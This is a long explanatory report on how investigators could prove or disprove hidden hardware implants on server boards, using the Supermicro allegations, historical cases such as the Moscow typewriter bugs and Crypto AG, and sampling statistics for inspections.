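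Physical proof is even harder to obtain if the attacker altered a chip that belongs on the board. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied public images of four chips in which earlier researchers had swapped some of the cells, the small building blocks of the circuit. Their method found every swap and gave fewer false alarms than the earlier method on three of the four chips. But in all four chips they found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look identical or nearly identical in the images. By swapping such cells, they designed a backdoor that lets an ordinary program take control of a processor and that this kind of inspection would not reveal. More elaborate microscopy might distinguish some of the cells, but it would be expensive. Images that show no changes are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, even when investigators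 can compare them with the complete design.

X-ray imaging may eventually make it unnecessary to destroy the chip. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes a technique that produced a detailed three-dimensional image of the wiring in part of an Intel processor. Dorschel and colleagues say that such methods so far either have limited resolution or need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator used as an X-ray source. A laboratory with only one specimen should finish its live tests before opening it.

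### Showing what it does

A hidden processor is suspicious, but to prove that it gives access or control, the laboratory has to run the server with the part in place and record the signals on either side of it. If the part sits between the BMC and its flash chip, the recording might show the chip sending one set of instructions and the BMC receiving another, which is how Hudson's device worked. Harrison and colleagues point out that a BMC that checks a digital signature on its firmware would reject such a change, so on a newer board the laboratory would also have to explain how the part got past the check.

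The laboratory should then remove the part to see whether the effect stops, and solder it to a reference board to see whether the effect moves with it. Zhu and colleagues did this with the odd transistor on their motherboards, swapping it among four boards, and the electrical differences followed the transistor. To check whether soldering itself could disturb the readings, they also removed and refitted the main processors on one set of development boards. The readings shifted by at most 11.4 on a scale where the alarm threshold was 100.

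The laboratory would also have to show that the part communicates, since Bloomberg's sources described chips that contacted outside computers. It would put the server on an isolated network, record everything the server tried to send, and compare this with a clean server running the same software. Altered firmware could produce the same traffic, so the laboratory would have to show that the traffic stops when the part is removed. A lack of unusual traffic would prove little, because the part may be waiting for a signal or a date, and the computers that a 2015 chip was supposed to contact have probably been gone for years. The laboratory could still record attempts to reach them, and could imitate their replies if it had read the part's code.

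Even a part that defeats a security check may have nothing to do with spying. One of the counterfeit Cisco switches had an extra component on the underside of its processor board, with two wires to the power supply and two to the data lines of a memory chip, much as a reader of the Bloomberg report would expect of an implant. F-Secure also found that one of the counterfeits bypassed the switch's start-up protection through a previously unknown flaw. But the purpose seems to have been to make a forged product run Cisco's software. Janushkevich concluded, "with a reasonable level of confidence", that nobody had added a backdoor.

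### A second laboratory and another owner

A second laboratory examining the same board can catch the first one's mistakes, but it will be fooled by the same hoax. It should work from the board itself, not the first laboratory's report, to avoid the kind of prompting that FitzPatrick suspected with Bloomberg's sources. A second specimen from an unconnected owner is much stronger evidence because it makes a local repair, a prank or a contaminated custody record an unlikely explanation. Finding the same part in the same position on both boards would point to a common source upstream.

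If attackers intercepted only one target's hardware to install an implant, there might be only one specimen. Proof would then have to depend on an exceptionally good custody record.

### One unexpected part

In a hypothetical case, an operator retires a server and finds a part smaller than a grain of rice between the BMC and the flash chip. The designer's parts list has nothing at that position. The part could be an undocumented revision, a counterfeit, something the factory added, or something an intruder added after the purchase, including in transit to the buyer. The following results would distinguish these explanations.

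| Test | Undocumented revision | Counterfeit part | Tampering after purchase | Tampering at the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and suppliers' records | An order or change note for the part | An order for a genuine part, perhaps from a doubtful supplier | Nothing | No approved change; the factory's file may differ from the designer's |
| Other boards from the batch | Have the same part | Some have it | Don't have it | Some or all have it, including unopened spares |
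| Soldering | By machine | By machine, or signs that the part is recycled | Often by hand, with residue or scratches | By machine |
| Copper tracks | Laid out for the part | Match the design | Match the design, with cuts or added wires | Laid out for the part, against the design |
| Inside the part | An ordinary component | A poor or relabelled version of an ordinary component | Logic or memory with no legitimate job | Logic or memory with no legitimate job |
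| Effect on the server | What the revision was for | None, or faults | Unauthorised control | Unauthorised control |

The operator should begin with the records and the other boards, because those checks are inexpensive and damage nothing. If the manufacturer produces an old purchase order for the part and every board in the batch has it, the part is probably not an implant, although someone should still open one in case the order was a cover. The counterfeit explanation fits poorly unless the entire board is a forgery, as with the Cisco switches, because a counterfeit part normally replaces one that the design calls for.

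It is hardest to tell whether a board was altered during manufacture or afterwards. The part may be identical inside and have the same effect on the server in both cases, so the evidence has to come from the tracks, the soldering and comparison with other boards. Skilled hand soldering can pass for machine work. Tracks are better evidence because nobody can easily add copper to the inner layers of a finished board, and a part buried between those layers almost certainly went in when the board was made. But an intruder with enough money could have a complete altered board made outside the manufacturer's factory and swap it for the original in transit. Only boards with the same alteration from other customers, or from the manufacturer's own sealed stock, would make that unlikely.

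### A planted specimen

The demonstrations by Hudson and Elkins make a hoax easier to imagine. Anyone with similar skills could buy a used Supermicro board, solder on a device that takes over the BMC, and give it to a journalist with a false account of where it came from. The board would pass nearly every test described above, because the implant would work.

Many people would have a motive. A speculator could have made a lot of money from the fall in Supermicro's shares. A competitor might want the company's customers, and a government might want to discredit Chinese manufacturing.

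The best protection against forgery is for the investigators to choose the boards themselves, from several owners who don't know one another, and to include spares still in the factory's packaging. A forger cannot easily reach all of those. Small inconsistencies can also expose a fake. F-Secure compared the serial numbers displayed when the switches started up with the labels on the parts, since a mismatch suggests that somebody has replaced something. If the date code on the suspect chip is later than the board's sale, the chip could not have been installed at the factory. An earlier date code proves little, because old chips are easy to buy. A coordinator can also mix the specimen with clean boards and deliberately altered ones, so that the laboratory doesn't know which board is the suspect one.

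Someone with access to a real specimen could also replace it with a clean board before the second laboratory received it. A CT scan or an impedance curve recorded on the first day would help show that the second laboratory received the same board that left the first. If the accused company and an independent observer both watch the package being opened, they will find it harder to dispute the contents later.

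### Who put it there

All of this could prove that somebody tampered with the boards and still leave open whether the Chinese state was responsible.

Physical evidence is fairly good at narrowing down where and when hardware was altered. Boards and chips carry date codes and batch marks, and batches may also differ in invisible ways. Zhu and colleagues discovered from impedance curves alone that their boards from one vendor came from two batches. If altered boards all came from one subcontractor in the same few weeks, investigators would know where to look, but not whether the owner, a bribed engineer or an outsider had made the change. Dorschel and colleagues note that a single person with access to a chip's design files can alter them, either inside the factory or by intercepting them on the way, and that the normal production line will then build the altered design. The same is true of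 a circuit board, and in that case the factory would be a victim.

Identifying the state responsible is harder still. The part's code might resemble known malware, or it might contact servers that a particular group has used before, but a careful attacker can buy ordinary chips and copy another group's habits. The pagers and walkie-talkies that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 show how well an attacker can hide a device's origin even when the tampering is beyond dispute. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (2025) describes a layered, false supply chain behind the pagers and says they were probably made elsewhere, at an undisclosed location.

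Bloomberg based its account of Chinese responsibility on intelligence rather than laboratory work. Proving that account would require the intelligence itself, or witnesses who could describe it first-hand, as well as a board containing the implant.

### Photographs and forensic reports

Since no board has appeared, weaker evidence may be all that anyone ever sees. A photograph can show that a part was present on something that looks like a particular model of board. It is useful if it shows the whole board and its serial number, because the manufacturer and other owners can then compare it with their own. A close-up of a tiny component is nearly useless, as Bloomberg's pictures of a catalogue part and the misidentified photographs shown to Patrick Gray both demonstrate. The complete data from a CT scan would be much better than any photograph, although it would not show what the part did.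 Other experts could examine the data slice by slice, trace the part's connections, and check the file for signs of editing.

An authenticated forensic report could change the dispute more than a picture could. Bloomberg's sources described two such reports, one by an outside firm and one by Amazon's own security team. If the firm confirmed that it had written a report describing an added chip, Amazon's statement that its only outside audit had found no hardware problems would be false. That would not by itself prove that the chip was an implant, since a genuine report can be wrong.

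A report is stronger proof if it gives enough detail for others to check for the implant. Janushkevich published photographs, part numbers, wiring and a digital fingerprint of the software, so anyone with a similar switch can open it and look. Harrison and colleagues found the technical details in the Bloomberg report insufficient to analyse the implant, even though Harrison works for Bloomberg's parent company, so they studied Hudson's and Elkins's devices instead. If a report of a real implant gave the board model, the position of the chip and the tracks it connected to, every other owner of that model would know where to look, and one of them might still have a specimen.

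## How were other claims of hidden hardware settled?

Some older disputes about hidden hardware were settled, although one took more than 40 years. In the US embassy case in Moscow, American investigators had the bugged machines themselves, and in two other cases someone obtained an intelligence agency's own papers. More recent claims about laptops, solar equipment and buses are still at least partly unresolved. They also show how an undocumented or exploitable feature can come to sound like a planted one.

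### The typewriters in Moscow

In 1983 the NSA learned that an allied government had found a Soviet bug in its embassy. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the bugged device as a teleprinter in Moscow. NSA analysts examined the bug and concluded that one so expensive to develop was unlikely to be the only one. The American search that followed was code-named GUNMAN. Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), written for the NSA, reconstructs the search from internal records and interviews.

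In February 1984 President Ronald Reagan approved a plan to replace the American embassy's electronic equipment and examine the old machines at NSA headquarters in Maryland. The operation removed about eleven tons of equipment and brought in about ten. The ambassador told his staff that they were getting an upgrade, and most of them did not learn the real reason.

About 25 people searched the old machines, comparing X-rays with those of known standards. On the evening of 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the rest of the machine and saw circuits around the keyboard. The next morning his colleagues argued about them, because some typewriters had electronic memory that could have explained extra circuits. They decided it was probably a bug because so many of the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the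 machine.

The engineers then compared the typewriter with a clean one, part by part, and worked out what the bar did. It sensed the magnetic disturbance as the machine turned its typing ball to each letter, and sent the results to a listening post in short radio bursts. Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained bugs. After the NSA trained people from other agencies to search, ten more turned up in Moscow and Leningrad.

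The design ruled out an innocent explanation. The bar looked like a single piece of metal. The bug filtered out the signals that one type of American detector searched for. It transmitted in the same band as Soviet television stations, and its operators could turn it off remotely during inspections.

The evidence about who installed the bugs was much weaker. The FBI tried to trace the typewriters through inventory records, but the State Department routinely destroyed those every two years. Investigators thought Soviet intelligence had most likely fitted the bugs while Soviet customs held the machines, which would make this a case of interdiction. The missing records did little to weaken the main finding, because sixteen machines in two cities contained five versions of the same device.

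An earlier inspection, in 1978, had missed the bugs. A technician assumed that any alteration to the embassy's typewriters would be in the power system, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the starting capacitor, but the bugs at that time ran on batteries. Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy's chimney that year, and nobody worked out what it was for. The first bugged typewriter had arrived in 1976, so the bugs went undetected for about eight years.

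CBS broke the story in March 1985, eight months after the find, and relied on anonymous sources, as Bloomberg did in 2018. CBS correctly reported that Soviet agents had bugged the typewriters, and its figure of about a dozen was close. Other journalists then got the mechanism wrong. *Discover* magazine published a theory that a microphone timed the typing ball, and *Time* speculated that each character had an electronic signature. Technical mistakes like those in Bloomberg's reports are therefore a poor reason to conclude that nothing happened. Unlike Bloomberg's reports, however, the CBS story was soon followed by US government actions that suggested it was right. The director of the CIA hunted for the leaker, the State Department set up a new security bureau, and Congress provided $35 million for embassy security.

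Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, because the NSA both analysed the bugs and published the history, and its standing in Washington rose as a result. But the agency has put one of the metal bars on display in its museum, and the French discovery came first. Maneki does not record any Soviet reply, though a denial would hardly have mattered when the Americans had sixteen specimens.

### Intercepted parcels

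The papers that Edward Snowden leaked settled whether the NSA intercepted equipment in transit and altered it, even though no one produced an altered device. They included an internal account from 2010, published in 2014 with a photograph of people opening a box marked with Cisco's name. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. Like Supermicro, Cisco made equipment that someone else had allegedly altered, but the suspect in Cisco's case was its own government.

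The people who ran the programme wrote the papers for their colleagues, so they had little reason to invent it. The US government also charged Snowden with theft, which implies that the papers he took were real. The papers therefore prove that the NSA altered devices, but no customer is known to have presented one, and someone who owns a Cisco router from those years still can't tell from the papers whether it was altered.

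### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company and rigged many of its products so that they could read customers' messages. The manufacturer itself designed the weakness into the machines, so they did not contain implants in the strict sense. The case is still relevant because the company denied a true accusation for decades.

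In 1977, Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered it to weaken machines meant for export. The police consulted the army's signals office, which advised them to obtain a suspect machine from abroad. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, the office did not gain access to a suitable machine until 1982. A year later, it said it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the accusation. Its staff had found a mismatch between the machine's circuits and the user documentation, but that could have been an ordinary mistake.

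The owners, the CIA and the BND, wanted weaknesses to look like mistakes. *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) draws on internal histories from both agencies, obtained by *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF. The agencies agreed that a rigged encryption method had to pass the usual statistical tests and, if anyone found the flaw, be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". They adopted these rules around 1980, so the rules may not have applied to the machine the Swiss examined. Still, a competent laboratory with a specimen and a specific accusation to test could not settle the matter.

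Witnesses did not settle the Crypto AG case either. Iran arrested Hans Buehler, one of the company's salesmen, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He then took his suspicions to the Swiss press. In 1994 the Swiss police questioned him again, along with 20 other people who had worked for the company or sat on its boards. Only two could describe any manipulation, and the rest had just heard rumours. The police also tried to find out who owned the company, but they could trace it only to a foundation in Liechtenstein, and they gave up in 1995. Two years later, at Crypto AG's request, they sent it a letter summarising their inconclusive investigation.

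Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG, and it was collecting technical details so that it could read messages from the weak machines itself. But it told the police it had no indication that foreign intelligence services were behind the company. GPDel found that only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew the truth at any one time. No defence minister learned of it until 2019.

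By then journalists had been reporting the story for years. *The Baltimore Sun* described the NSA's dealings with Crypto AG in 1995, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts around that time. Iran, which had arrested Buehler, kept buying from the company. When the *Post* published its article, Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote that the news was really the classified documents rather than the rigging itself.

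The *Post* and ZDF had a 96-page history that the CIA completed in 2004 and an oral history that German officials compiled in 2008. Their source let them publish only excerpts, but there were good reasons to accept the documents. US and German officials did not dispute their authenticity. Swissinfo reports that Bernd Schmidbauer, a former minister in the German chancellery, confirmed the operation in full. The parliamentary delegation obtained its own copy of the CIA history from Swiss intelligence and had no doubt that it was genuine, despite finding factual errors in it about Switzerland. The delegation also had the Swiss service's files, which had survived in a former command bunker. It called their survival a stroke of luck, since Swiss agencies had destroyed many other records.

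Some details remain in dispute. According to the CIA history, the company's managers told Georg Stucky, a Swiss politician on its board, who the owners were. Stucky told the delegation in 2020 that he had not known.

### Laptops and solar inverters

In 2021, Bloomberg cited court testimony that a Marine network manager had given in 2010. He said that Lenovo laptops sold to the US military had an extra chip that recorded what users entered and sent it to China, and that the Marines had to take the machines off the network. He was well placed to know about the removal, but his muddled description of the chip suggests that he had heard about the hardware from somebody else. He was less likely to lie under oath, but he could still have misunderstood what he was told. Lenovo told Bloomberg that it had not known about the testimony and that the military had not raised any concern with the company.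 Nobody has shown one of the laptops in public, and sixteen years after the testimony there is no more reason to believe or reject the claim than there was at the time.

The claim about solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the electricity grid, is more recent. In May 2025 Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* cited two unnamed people who said that some inverters made in China contained unexplained communication equipment. One of them said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such equipment, including cellular radios. The product documents did not list these parts. The two people feared that someone could use them to bypass the firewalls that electricity companies install to stop inverters from communicating directly with China.

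Reuters could not establish how many devices anyone had examined and did not identify the manufacturers, so no particular company had an accusation to answer. pv magazine (2025) could not verify the report. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for details and credible named sources.

Even if the two people were right about the radios, the parts may not have been implants. Manufacturers build inverters to allow remote access for updates and maintenance. A manufacturer might have used the same circuit board in several models, with a radio that only some customers needed, or added a service link and left it out of the manual. An undocumented radio is still a security problem, because the owner can't protect a connection they don't know about. To show that it was malicious, an investigator would need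 evidence of intent, such as a disguised part, a hidden connection to the power controls, or firmware that concealed the radio's traffic. The typewriter bugs had several such features, but Reuters described none in the inverters.

The US government acted anyway in July 2026, when a bureau of the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, listed foreign-made inverters as a national security threat, according to Touriño Jacobo (2026) in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*. Bonner (2026), in *Concerns over lack of clarity, transparency as US bans foreign power inverters*, covered complaints about how the decision was made and explained. While officials were still drafting the ban, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "overstretching" the idea of national security, according to Ma (2026) in *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*, published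 in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. The embassy's objection does not show whether the radios existed.

The ban doesn't show that either. Ma, citing Reuters, attributes it to concern that China *could* use inverters to disrupt power supplies. A government can reasonably restrict equipment on those grounds without evidence of anything hidden in it. According to DW, there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

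### A bus inside a mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, took a more useful approach to a similar worry. In 2025 it tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where they had no contact with outside networks. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* names both manufacturers and gives the main findings.

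Unlike the Dutch bus, the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air. It did so through a Romanian SIM card, and the same connection reached the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or put it out of action. It did not report that anyone had done so, even as a test. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to anyone. The bus was easy to isolate because it had only one link to the outside. Ruter began installing a way to delay incoming updates and inspect them first.

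Yutong said that remote control was "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports Yutong as saying that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not the vehicle's controls. This describes how Yutong uses the connection, while Ruter was concerned with what the connection would allow. The two conflict on that point because Ruter found a route to the power system. Ruter still has the buses, so an independent engineer could settle the disagreement by trying to stop one remotely.

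Ruter found a connection for software updates and no hidden part. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* linked the risk to over-the-air updates in modern buses generally. But the finding became more dramatic as it spread. Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed the buses' manufacturer "could remotely turn them off". Ruter's own qualification appeared in the next paragraph, so someone who stopped reading before it might well remember a secret off switch.

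### The cases compared

| Case | Who had a specimen | Who examined it | What became public | Reply from the accused | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow typewriters | US government | NSA, with help from other agencies | News reports, then a detailed official history | None in the NSA's history | 11 months from tip to discovery; 8 more to the first news report |
| NSA interdiction | No customer known to have one | Nobody in public | Internal papers and a photograph | No denial that the papers were genuine | About four years from the internal account to publication |
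| Crypto AG | Customers, and briefly the Swiss | Swiss army signals office, inconclusively | Excerpts from internal histories; a parliamentary report | Denied it, knowing it was true | 43 years from the accusation to police |
| Lenovo laptops | Supposedly the US military | Unknown | Court testimony | Unaware of the testimony | Unsettled after 16 years |
| Solar inverters | Not stated | Not stated | Two anonymous accounts | No manufacturer named; the embassy opposed the ban | Still unsettled at the time of the US ban, 14 months later |
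| Yutong buses | Ruter | Ruter and outside experts | Named models and main findings | Remote control "technically impossible" | Ruter confirmed the connection in one round of tests |

A specimen settled the typewriter case because the bug was a physical object with no legitimate purpose. The Swiss had a specimen in the Crypto AG case too, but a deliberate weakness in an encryption method can look just like bad design. Only the owners' papers showed that it was intentional. An added chip on a Supermicro board would be more like the typewriter bug. Altered firmware could be like either case, because an attacker might write an obvious spying program or introduce a flaw that resembles the many accidental ones in BMC software.

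Documents could also settle the Supermicro dispute, even if nobody produces a board. An authentic FBI case file describing a laboratory's examination of one would be much better evidence than another anonymous official's claim. The Crypto AG papers were convincing because other people held separate records to check them against, and a single leaked page about Supermicro would need similar support.

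### What the denials were worth

Crypto AG's history shows that a company's confident denial does not prove its innocence. In 1994 its chief executive, Michael Grupe, went on Swiss television and disputed accusations that he knew were true. The CIA's historians thought that his "credible" performance might have saved the operation. In 1982, Argentina had suspected that its Crypto AG machines let Britain read its messages during the Falklands War. Kjell-Ove Widman, an adviser at the company who was secretly working for the intelligence agencies, assured the Argentines that their main model was "unbreakable", and they kept buying.

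But the spies owned Crypto AG, so its denials came from the culprit. Bloomberg described Apple and Amazon as victims, and no victim in these cases found a bug and then published a detailed denial. The victims mostly kept quiet. Swissinfo noted that the governments that had bought rigged machines said very little in 2020, since commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. Apple and Amazon could have kept quiet too. The typewriter case does show that a victim may mislead its own staff, as the ambassador did with his story about an upgrade, and that an organisation can replace tons of equipment without most employees learning why. But Apple denied removing the servers at all, and people would have noticed their removal whatever reason they were given.

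Supermicro makes the equipment, as Crypto AG did, but Bloomberg did not claim that Supermicro's management had helped the attackers, so its executives are better compared with Crypto AG's ordinary employees. Buehler sold rigged machines for years without knowing it, and could have sincerely denied it. Two Crypto AG engineers worked out that they could break one model's encryption by comparing 100 characters of coded text with the original message, but did not learn who was behind the weakness.

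The Swiss intelligence service's answer to the police matters more for the American officials' statements. It shows that an agency may give investigators in its own government a false answer to protect a source of intelligence, and that ministers and parliamentary overseers can be unaware of the truth for decades. Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, or James Baker, the FBI's lawyer, could have been unaware in the same way. The motives would have been different, though, because the Swiss service was benefiting from the rigged machines, whereas the US government would have been hiding an attack on American companies, some of which it supposedly wanted to warn.

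### Why the cases give no base rate

Three of these six claims turned out to be true, but that does not mean about half of all such claims are. The three are famous because someone proved them. False claims are rarely settled so clearly, since disproving one could require access to every device that might have been altered, and few organisations publish an account of a search that found nothing. F-Secure's study of counterfeit Cisco switches is an exception. Most false claims probably drop out of the news, and then look the same as true claims that nobody managed to prove.

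The count also omits successful implants that nobody suspected, since they never led to a claim. Swiss officials discovered in the 2000s that a second Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure encryption equipment to their own government. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) adds that the public learned the company's name, Omnisec, only when a Swiss broadcaster revealed it in November 2020, two years after the company had dissolved. Nobody can tell how many similar cases are still secret.

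The same bias limits what the proved cases can show about denials. They give some idea of how a company behaves when an accusation is true, but not of how often innocent companies issue the same denials. Crypto AG's lies are therefore a good reason to give a manufacturer's denial little weight, but not to count Supermicro's denial as evidence against the company.

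## Why does a clean inspection not show that every server is clean?

In October 2018, two weeks after Bloomberg's first report, Supermicro promised its customers a review. On 11 December it announced that an outside firm had tested a "representative sample" of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware, which Supermicro said "should lay to rest" the accusations. Such an inspection can show that added chips are not widespread, but it can seldom show that there are none, because a few altered boards could easily be missing from the sample, and the tests might not detect those included.

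### What the auditor tested

The sample included the type of board pictured in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies it named, and newer boards. In the Reuters report *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, Menn (2018) cited a person familiar with the analysis who identified the firm as Nardello & Co. The person said Nardello had also examined software and design files, and had found no unauthorised components or outgoing signals.

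Supermicro did not publish the firm's report or say how many boards it examined, and described the methods only as a thorough examination and "a range of functional tests". It also did not name the auditor and declined to comment further (Fleishman, 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*). Customers could ask for more detail. Bloomberg later asked who had chosen the samples, but the company did not answer (Robertson and Riley, 2021, *The Long Hack*).

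It is unclear whether Nardello saw a board that Apple or Amazon had owned. Supermicro's phrase, "motherboards purchased by companies referenced in the article", could mean boards from those companies' own servers or just boards of the same model. Menn's source spoke of "versions" sold to the two companies, which suggests the same model. If so, the boards Nardello saw could all have been clean even if somebody had altered every board that went to Apple.

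### How many boards are enough?

Suppose inspectors pick n boards at random from a very large batch, use a test that never misses an implant, and find nothing. If a share p of the batch had implants, the chance of drawing n clean boards would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the share of altered boards, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Process Excellence Network, a site for quality managers, gives an example in which 300 items all pass a test, justifying 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. If Nardello tested 30 boards chosen at random, up to about 10 percent of the batch could still have had implants. If it tested 3,000, the figure would be 0.1 percent.

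The 95 percent means that if the share of boards with implants had been any higher, the inspection would have had at least a 95 percent chance of finding one. It is not the probability that the boards are clean, which also depends on how likely an implant was to begin with.

An owner can calculate how many servers to inspect for a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered server. If D of N servers are altered and inspectors choose n at random, each altered server has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and the chance that the sample misses all D is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this to 0.05 gives n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/D)). The table applies the formula to 7,000 servers, the number that Bloomberg attributed to Apple, and to 12,500, which would hold 100,000 AI chips at eight to a server.

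| Altered servers | Inspections needed among 7,000 | Inspections needed among 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 290 | 520 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 6,650 | 11,900 |

If 1 percent of the servers are altered, inspecting about 290 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in either fleet. But if the attacker altered a fixed number of servers, the number of inspections needed grows with the size of the fleet. If only one server was altered, a 95 percent chance of finding it requires inspecting 95 percent of the fleet.

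A clean result can therefore be strong evidence against an allegation that dozens of servers were altered, but almost no evidence against an allegation that only one was. Suppose 290 servers chosen at random from 7,000 all pass a perfect test. Someone who had thought there was a 10 percent chance that 70 of the 7,000 were altered should lower that estimate to about 0.6 percent. If the allegation was that one server was altered, the same 10 percent estimate should fall only to 9.6 percent.

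### The formula in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this formula when it checks that countries have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its inspectors measure a random sample of containers and compare the results with the operator's records. In the IAEA's safeguards glossary, D is the smallest number of containers someone would have to falsify to obtain a given amount of material.

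A technical manual from the IAEA (1982) gives the example of a uranium fuel plant with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium. Someone diverting 1,500 kilograms would have to empty at least 75 items, so inspecting 470 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The formula for the sample size is approximate, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in every case relevant to safeguards it gives at most three more samples than an exact calculation.

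The method is efficient because the diverter needs a lot of uranium. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking rules on AI training, has a similar advantage. Its inspectors look for tampering by the chips' owner, and they have to catch only one chip from each large training run, which uses many chips. But a spy might need only one altered server with access to the right network, and then D is 1.

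Nuclear inspectors also benefit when a diverter takes less from each item, because the diverter must then tamper with more items. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors use quick measurements to find containers that are empty or nearly so, and save the most precise methods, such as chemical analysis, for smaller discrepancies. In the manual's example, a diverter who takes less than 4 kilograms from each item to evade the quick test has to tamper with at least 375 items, so a sample of 96 is enough for the more careful test. An attacker who hides a chip inside a board instead of on its surface has to spend more on each board, but does not have to alter more boards. Finding buried chips therefore takes at least as many inspections as finding visible ones, and each inspection costs more.

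The IAEA's common targets for the chance of detection are 20, 50 and 90 percent. A 20 percent chance of being caught may deter a government that expects further inspections, but a buyer who wants to know whether a particular cluster is clean would learn very little from an inspection with those odds.

### Tests that miss implants

The figures so far assume a perfect test. The IAEA's glossary separates the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of recognising it, and finding an implant requires both selection and recognition. If a test catches only half of the implants it is used on, and misses them at random, the owner needs twice as many inspections for the same chance of finding one. The owner of 7,000 servers would need about 590 inspections to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of 70 altered servers, and about 3,600 to find one of ten. If four or fewer were altered, even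 testing every server would not give a 95 percent chance.

Real tests probably don't miss implants at random. A camera may catch every chip on the surface of a board but none between its layers. If an attacker always hid the chip between the layers, a camera inspection of all 7,000 servers would find nothing, however many were altered. Repeating the inspection wouldn't help, because the camera would miss the same chips each time.

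In describing the inspection, Supermicro did not say whether Nardello could have found a buried chip. Functional tests show that a board does what it should, and a well-designed implant would not interfere with that. Mike Quinn, who said the US Air Force had briefed him about the chips, told Bloomberg that the attackers knew the design well enough for an altered board to pass quality tests. If he was right, passing them again in 2018 would be weak evidence that a board was clean. Watching for outgoing signals is more useful, but it would miss a dormant chip.

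Grinding a board down to look for a buried part destroys the board, and a clean result applies only to that board. An owner could test every server without damaging it and grind down a few. But if ten of 7,000 servers had chips that only grinding would reveal, destroying 290 boards would have about a 35 percent chance of including at least one of them.

A more sensitive test may also raise more false alarms. The IAEA generally keeps the probability of a false alarm low, at around 1 percent. At that rate, testing 1,800 clean boards would produce about 18 alarms, and inspectors would have to explain each one before calling the fleet clean. Most would turn out to be caused by substituted parts or differences between batches, so after the first dozen, inspectors might dismiss the next one too quickly.

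### Samples that are not random

The formulas also assume that every server has the same chance of selection. A sample described as "representative" may not meet this assumption, because somebody may have just picked a few boards of each type. That is a sensible way to compare designs, but it provides no basis for calculating an upper bound.

A biased sample can miss altered servers that a random sample would probably catch. Suppose 70 of 7,000 servers are altered. A random sample of 290 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If inspectors are only a tenth as likely to pick an altered server as they would be in a random draw, perhaps because most of the altered ones are in a restricted building, that chance drops to about 25 percent. If all of them are in a building that the inspectors never enter, it drops to zero.

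An inspection can also miss altered servers if the attacker targeted only some of them. Engadget (2018) pointed out that the audit did not rule out chips on specific units rather than whole batches. Robertson and Riley reported in 2021 that small batches of boards had been altered. If so, a sample from ordinary stock would probably still have been clean, so Nardello's result is weak evidence against their account.

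Random selection solves much of this problem if it covers everything. The IAEA's manual divides the fuel plant's items into seven groups and calculates the chance of missing the theft entirely for three ways of spreading it among them. The chance is between 4 and 5 percent each time, so a diverter who knows the sampling plan gains almost nothing by choosing where to steal. The owner of a server fleet could get similar protection by sampling randomly from every model, delivery and building.

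Inspectors can do much better still if they have good reason to suspect a particular delivery. If the 70 altered servers all arrived in one shipment of 500, testing about 20 of them would give a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. But if those 20 were clean, the owner would have learned nothing about the 6,500 servers outside that shipment.

Inspectors also have to be sure that they are looking at the right servers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, with conspiring to send servers with restricted AI chips to China. The case doesn't involve implants, but the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes thousands of non-working replica servers, allegedly placed in warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. Prosecutors say that before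 a government inspection, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges.

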